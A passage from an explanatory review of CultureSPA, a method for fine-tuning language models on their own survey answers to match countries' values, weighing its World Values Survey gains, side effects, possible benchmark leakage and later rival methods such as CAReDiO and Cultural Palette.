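|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 66.1 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Europe | 69.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +5.8 |
| Asia | 65.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +4.1 |
| Africa | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Oceania | 70.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +4.8 |

The claim doesn't hold for basic CultureSPA on Llama under this prompt. Scores rose in 14 of the 18 countries and fell in Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. The Americas gained twice as much as Africa, and the gap between the best and worst countries' scores widened from 13.1 points to 14.8. Canada, already the best match, gained 2.1 points, while Ethiopia lost 1.5 and became the worst match.

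Training on cross-culture data fits the claim much better. It raised the scores of 16 countries, lowered Germany's by half a point and Australia's by a hundredth of a point, and narrowed the gap to 12.5. Basic training raised scores by 1.2 points for the seven North American, Western European and Oceanian countries and by 1.0 for the other eleven, while training on cross-culture data raised them by 1.0 for the seven and 2.3 for the eleven.

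Two trained versions, each tested with four prompts, give eight comparisons with untrained Llama. Africa gained more than the average in six of them, and by 2.4 points or more in all four with survey examples. Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe gained in all eight, so "stable" is a fair description of them, though not of Ethiopia, which fell in three. The only other countries that gained every time were Bolivia and the United States. The claim is therefore roughly right for Llama, but weakest for the version of the method that is easiest to defend as free of outside data. On Mistral, Africa gained less than the average of 3.9 points.

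The American gains are a little surprising, since the United States had the fewest shifted answers and so the fewest training examples. The gains probably came in part from other countries' examples. That could be because the model learned how countries relate, but it could equally be because the model just got better at using a country's name.

### Relations between countries

A model could match each country slightly better and still mix up which countries resemble each other. To check this, Xu and colleagues scored the model's answers for each country against its answers for every other country, 153 pairs in all, and did the same with the real survey answers. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's pattern of similarities fits the real one exactly, apart from scale.

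The correlation was 0.87 for untrained Llama with the culture-aware prompt. It rose to 0.92 after training on cross-culture data, and to 0.96 when that trained model also had the cross-culture prompt and survey examples.

The rise to 0.92 is evidence against the worry that CultureSPA's training merely exaggerates the differences between countries. Stretching all the similarity scores by the same proportion would leave the correlation unchanged, so the pattern itself must have improved. But both trained results come from the cross-culture version, which uses a list of similar and different countries. If that list came from the survey, as seems likely, the researchers gave the model some of the relations they then tested. For the 0.96 result, the test prompt also included the list, along with real answers from the country. The researchers report no correlation for the untrained model with that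 prompt, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.92 to 0.96 is due to training. A correlation for the basic version would have been more useful than either of these results.

### More data, and effects on other abilities

Xu and colleagues also generated four times as much training data and tested whether training harmed the model's general abilities. They used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; GSM8K, which has school math word problems; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

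| Llama-3-8B | Cultural alignment | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.22 | 67.61 | 79.30 | 67.84 |
| Basic data, about 60,000 examples | 67.29 | 67.69 | 77.94 | 69.13 |
| Same amount, from one survey question per topic | 67.28 | 67.53 | 78.32 | 68.39 |
| About 240,000 examples | 67.53 | 67.97 | 78.39 | 66.54 |

Quadrupling the data added only 0.24 points of alignment. The cross-culture data, with about a quarter more examples than the basic set, added 0.72, so changing the prompt that produces the answers seems more worthwhile than generating more of them. In the earlier comparison, going from 80 to 100 per cent of the basic data added 0.66. It is hard to see why those last 12,000 examples would add more than the next 180,000 unless a good part of these differences is noise.

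Training hardly changed the MMLU score. The score on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 mathematics problems, fell by 0.9 to 1.4 points. The largest fall is about 18 problems, which could be chance in a single comparison, but the score fell in all three trained versions. These problems usually need written working, so a small real loss wouldn't be surprising after training on tens of thousands of responses that were just a number. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method may improve instruction-following, but there isn't much support for that, since the IFEval score rose in two versions and fell in the one with the most data. Overall the side effects look minor, at least for the basic version, the only one they tested this way.

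## What the survey scores leave untested

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that all their alignment scores come from World Values Survey (WVS) questions, with no test in other settings such as open conversation, and that they cover only 18 countries. The survey wave they used has real answers from 39 more. Scoring the trained model on some of those would have shown whether the training also helps with countries it didn't include.

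### Testing on the questions that seeded the training

CultureSPA is tested on the same 260 survey questions it starts from. The model never trains on people's answers to them, but it may have trained on close copies of the questions. *Cultural Palette* (Yuan, Di and colleagues, 2024) warns that building training data from the WVS can leak values from the benchmark into the model.

One experiment used a single starting question per topic, so 247 of the 260 test questions played no part in writing the training questions. The average score fell by only 0.01. This is fairly good evidence that little of the gain came from training questions that closely copied test questions.

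The generated questions still overlap with the survey in their topics and numbered options. The prompts also tell the model that it is filling out the World Values Survey, whose questions and results are widely available online. The training may partly bring out the model's memory of published results, which would help less on a different survey.

*RLHF*, a survey by Sharma, Mehta and Raina, wrongly classifies CultureSPA as reinforcement learning. It also reports results for the method outside the WVS, on a social etiquette test called NormAd-ETI, but those results aren't in the CultureSPA paper.

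### Results on other tests

The best evidence on whether the gains carry over comes from a rival method, *CAReDiO*, which Jing Yao and colleagues tested against CultureSPA. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 CultureSPA examples per culture, for 15 cultures. The comparison below is with the same models untrained, under a role-play prompt that describes the model as a chatbot from the country. In each cell, the role-play score comes first and the CultureSPA score second:

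| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 64.96 / 62.00 | 67.22 / 67.76 | 63.93 / 58.49 |
| Global Attitudes survey, most common answer | 55.83 / 52.83 | 54.84 / 56.59 | 54.10 / 54.09 |
| CulturalBench-Easy, facts about cultures | 72.38 / 70.92 | 81.33 / 81.40 | 68.83 / 69.10 |
| CulturalBench-Hard | 36.73 / 36.25 | 48.28 / 48.00 | 38.58 / 38.22 |
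| Prism, open-ended replies rated 1 to 5 | 3.36 / 3.11 | 4.57 / 4.43 | 3.58 / 2.81 |
| Average, with Prism multiplied by 20 | 59.44 / 56.83 | 68.62 / 68.48 | 59.39 / 55.24 |

CultureSPA scored higher in only four of the 15 comparisons, three of them on Gemma. On the Global Attitudes survey, the test here most similar to the WVS, it raised Gemma's score by 1.75 points, lowered Qwen's by 3 and didn't change Llama's. The flat CulturalBench results are unsurprising, because a model can't learn new facts from its own answers.

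On two of the three models, CultureSPA did worse than role-play on the WVS. With CultureSPA, Llama-3.1 even scored below the 61.10 it got with no training and no role-play. These results don't fit Yao and colleagues' suspicion that methods rooted in the WVS do well on it and poorly elsewhere because of leakage. They look more like a failure to reproduce the original gain than a failure to generalise.

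The small amount of data may be part of the reason. A thousand examples is less than a third of what CultureSPA collects for an average country, and Xu and colleagues also saw almost no gain over the untrained model with 20 to 40 per cent of their data. But they never saw a loss of 5 points, so something else must differ. Yao and colleagues either generated the data with published code or used released datasets. If Qwen and Gemma trained on answers that Llama had given, the experiment didn't test self-generated data. The wording of the prompt may also matter, since CultureSPA trains a model to answer as a person from a country, not as a chatbot that knows the country well.

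This result is discouraging, though it comes from a competitor and the conditions probably didn't suit CultureSPA. It is still the only comparison discussed here that used CultureSPA's data, and it gives little reason to expect gains on other tests.

### From numbered options to conversation

CultureSPA trains a model to return the number of an option, and the alignment score tests the same skill. Chatbot users rarely ask for that. They might ask how to tell their parents about a divorce, and the model then has to work out whether culture matters to the question and what to say about it.

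Survey answers are an unreliable guide to open-ended replies, such as advice, because they aren't very stable even within surveys, as Khan and colleagues found when they changed the format of the questions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a similar finding by Ceron and colleagues, whose models changed their political answers when questions were rephrased or options reordered. It also describes a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often describe a group's likely spread of opinion but failed to reproduce it when answering as individuals. If knowledge doesn't carry over reliably between two ways of answering the same question, it may not carry over from choosing a number on a survey to writing a paragraph of advice.

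The Prism results in *CAReDiO* are the most direct test of CultureSPA in conversation. Prism is a collection of real conversations that people from 75 countries had with language models. Yao and colleagues selected 468 questions on topics where cultures differ, such as relationships or abortion, and had a language model rate the replies. Training on CultureSPA's data lowered the ratings of all three models, Llama's the most.

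Training on thousands of one-number responses could well make a model's replies shorter or blander. The study's human raters were told to give top marks only to detailed, nuanced answers, and if the automatic rater used similar criteria, a terse reply would have scored badly whatever values it expressed. The problem isn't specific to CultureSPA. All six older datasets in the comparison scored below role-play on Prism, on all three models, including those taken from online posts and web text. Only CAReDiO's data, with answers of up to 150 words, raised the ratings.

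### Disagreement within a country

The alignment score compares the model with each country's most common answer, however common that is. About 89 per cent of Americans in the WVS say that family is very important, but other questions divide people much more evenly. A model gets full marks for giving the most common answer either way. CultureSPA's training also leaves out differences within a country. Its prompt names a country but no age, sex or religion, and each question has at most one desired answer per country.

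Telling a model more about how people in a country disagree may even lower its score. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had models write short statements of a country's norms from a few real survey results and then answer other WVS questions with those statements in the prompt. In one version the models saw only the most common answer to each question, and in another they saw all the answers in order of popularity. The extra information lowered the scores of all three models, by 2.3 points for the largest model. The researchers suggest that it acted as noise, which makes sense when the score counts only the most common answer.

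In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) tested how cultural fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's answers. (Shaoyang Xu, the second author, appears to be the first author of CultureSPA.) They gave six models descriptions of 80 real respondents from each of 14 countries. The descriptions included each person's region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. The models answered 31 WVS questions as each of these people, in three wordings. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real answers from 20 respondents per country, 24,324 examples in all, and repeated the test.

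Alignment, measured as closeness to the real answers, rose for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. Diversity, measured as the average difference between answers for people from different countries, fell for every model. The results for the two models that CultureSPA also used were:

| | Diversity | Share of answers matching the most common human one | Different options chosen per question |
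|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 21.58 | 40.8% | 2.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 9.95 | 57.7% | 1.51 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 26.92 | 40.2% | 2.64 |
| Mistral-7B, after | 5.70 | 54.8% | 1.19 |
| Real people | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The diversity score concerns differences between countries, so the other two columns are more informative about disagreement among people in general. After training, Mistral gave the same answer for almost everyone on most questions. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every person, although 54 per cent of the real respondents trusted such people somewhat. The last row of the table helps show what a perfect CultureSPA score would mean, since the most common answer accounted for only half of what people said on these 31 questions.

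Some of this flattening probably occurs because the researchers always took the model's most probable option. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Hu and Collier in which details such as age and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. If such details predict so little about a person's answers, the best single guess for nearly everyone is the most common answer, and even a model whose probabilities matched the real percentages exactly would look flat. Taking the most probable option can't explain the answers on trust, where the models gave an option that most people hadn't chosen.

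CultureSPA wasn't part of the study, and the results shouldn't transfer to it unchanged. Training only on shifted answers should make the model's answers differ more between countries, and training on cross-culture data improved how well the model captured which countries resemble each other. But the method doesn't encourage different answers from people in the same country, so the model seems likely to understate differences among them.

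CultureSPA's scores are for whole countries, so they can also hide losses for particular groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on real survey data for the five groups it matched worst, defined by country, sex, age and education. The mismatch fell by 16.8 per cent, but older Chinese people replaced older Americans as the worst-matched groups. For the worst-matched group of Nigerians, Zhang and colleagues found that training on data from all 14 countries improved the match for three models and worsened it for three. Training without the American and Australian data worsened it for all six.

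### Knowledge the model doesn't have

CultureSPA can only bring out what a model has already learned. The method is most attractive for countries with little survey data, but those countries may also have little text online for a model to learn from. Liu, Kaneko and Chu, as summarised by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that seven models matched survey answers worst in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh, out of 64 countries. None of these four is among CultureSPA's 18 countries.

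A shortage of text isn't the whole explanation, though. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with people from all three countries, and the worst match was between the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, and Chinese people. Qwen3-4B is small, but it was presumably trained on plenty of Chinese text. A model can be trained on a great deal of text about a country and still answer badly for it, and in such cases a method like CultureSPA has more knowledge in the model to draw on.

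Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring what self-elicited knowledge is worth. In one version of their experiment, a model wrote its statements of a country's norms from nothing but the name of a topic. In another, it also saw the most common real answers to five survey questions on that topic. The changes in average alignment over 18 countries were:

| Model | Topic only | Topic and five real answers |
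|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | −0.03 | +0.44 |
| R1-Llama-8B | +0.64 | +1.67 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | +0.85 | +2.69 |

For the two models that benefited from both, a little real data helped about three times as much as the model's own knowledge. The smallest model also improved when it used statements written by a larger model, so it could use such knowledge even though it couldn't supply it. In *CAReDiO*, Qwen2.5-7B similarly did better with training data from more capable models than with data it had written itself, though its own data still helped. These results are averages over many countries, so they don't show how much worse self-elicitation works for the least documented ones.

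CultureSPA takes one answer per prompt, so it may also miss some of what the model knows. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 answer Global Attitudes questions in seven roles, such as an ordinary citizen or a sociologist, and took the consensus. Average accuracy rose from 58.6 to 59.9 per cent, with gains of 2.9 points for Poland, 1.1 for Nigeria and 0.7 for the United States. CultureSPA could adopt this method without outside data. It would correct occasional errors, but not a stereotype that the model repeats in every role.

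### What later methods change

*CAReDiO* changes how the training examples are chosen. Instead of keeping every shifted answer, it scores answers on two qualities, representativeness and distinctiveness, and rewrites the questions and answers over several rounds to raise both. To measure representativeness, a panel of simulated citizens and experts judges how strongly an answer points to a culture:

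$$\Delta_c(y \mid x) = \log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the culture. If a simulated expert gives Japan a probability of 10 per cent from the question alone and 40 per cent after reading the answer, the score is log 4. The method averages this score over the panel. Distinctiveness is higher when an answer differs from those the model gives for other cultures.

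CultureSPA's rule is closer to distinctiveness than to representativeness, although it compares answers with a default rather than with other cultures. When Yao and colleagues selected data for Qwen2.5-7B by distinctiveness alone, the model averaged 58.50 over four tests, barely above the 58.05 from role-play. Representativeness alone gave 59.43, and the two together gave 61.83. This suggests that difference alone is a weak filter, and that CultureSPA might improve by also checking whether an answer is typical.

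With the WVS included, CAReDiO averaged 62.51 on Qwen, 70.04 on Gemma and 63.07 on Llama, while CultureSPA averaged 56.83, 68.48 and 55.24. At least half of each lead comes from Prism, where CAReDiO's longer training answers are an obvious advantage. On the WVS, CAReDiO never beat role-play by more than 0.74 points, so it seems hard for either method to improve much on a simple prompt in that survey.

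*Cultural Palette* uses several models instead of one. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies to 7,805 Prism questions from the standpoint of each of five continents, then trained one model on each continent's replies. To answer for a country, the five models each write a draft, and a sixth model, which merges the five, turns the drafts into a final answer. The method needs no data from individual countries, but its cultural knowledge comes from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones it trains.

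Yuan and colleagues tested this on CultureSPA's 18 countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. They measured how well the model matched the whole spread of answers, which tests disagreement within countries better than CultureSPA's own score does. With Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 75.90 and a baseline called "Joint" scored 67.37. They credit Joint to Xu and colleagues, but it seems to borrow only the idea of one shared model and to train on Cultural Palette's data. The Joint result therefore isn't a score for CultureSPA, and the numbers aren't comparable with CultureSPA's. The Joint results for Qwen are best ignored, because all 18 are identical to the Llama results for simple prompting.

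Wang and colleagues work with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. For fine-tuning, they gave the model a survey question and the relevant norm, and had it generate reasoning until it reached the country's real answer. They then removed the norm from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning and answer, so that it would learn to bring up such norms on its own. Finally, they trained it to prefer its correct responses to its incorrect ones.

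This raised R1-Qwen-14B from 65.55 to 66.90, on the same kind of score and the same number of countries as CultureSPA. The gain of 1.35 isn't comparable with CultureSPA's, though it looks similar in size, because Wang and colleagues didn't run CultureSPA. They used different models, trained on 65 real answers per country, and tested on the remaining questions. The untrained model scored higher than the trained one, at 68.24, when they wrote the norms into its prompt.
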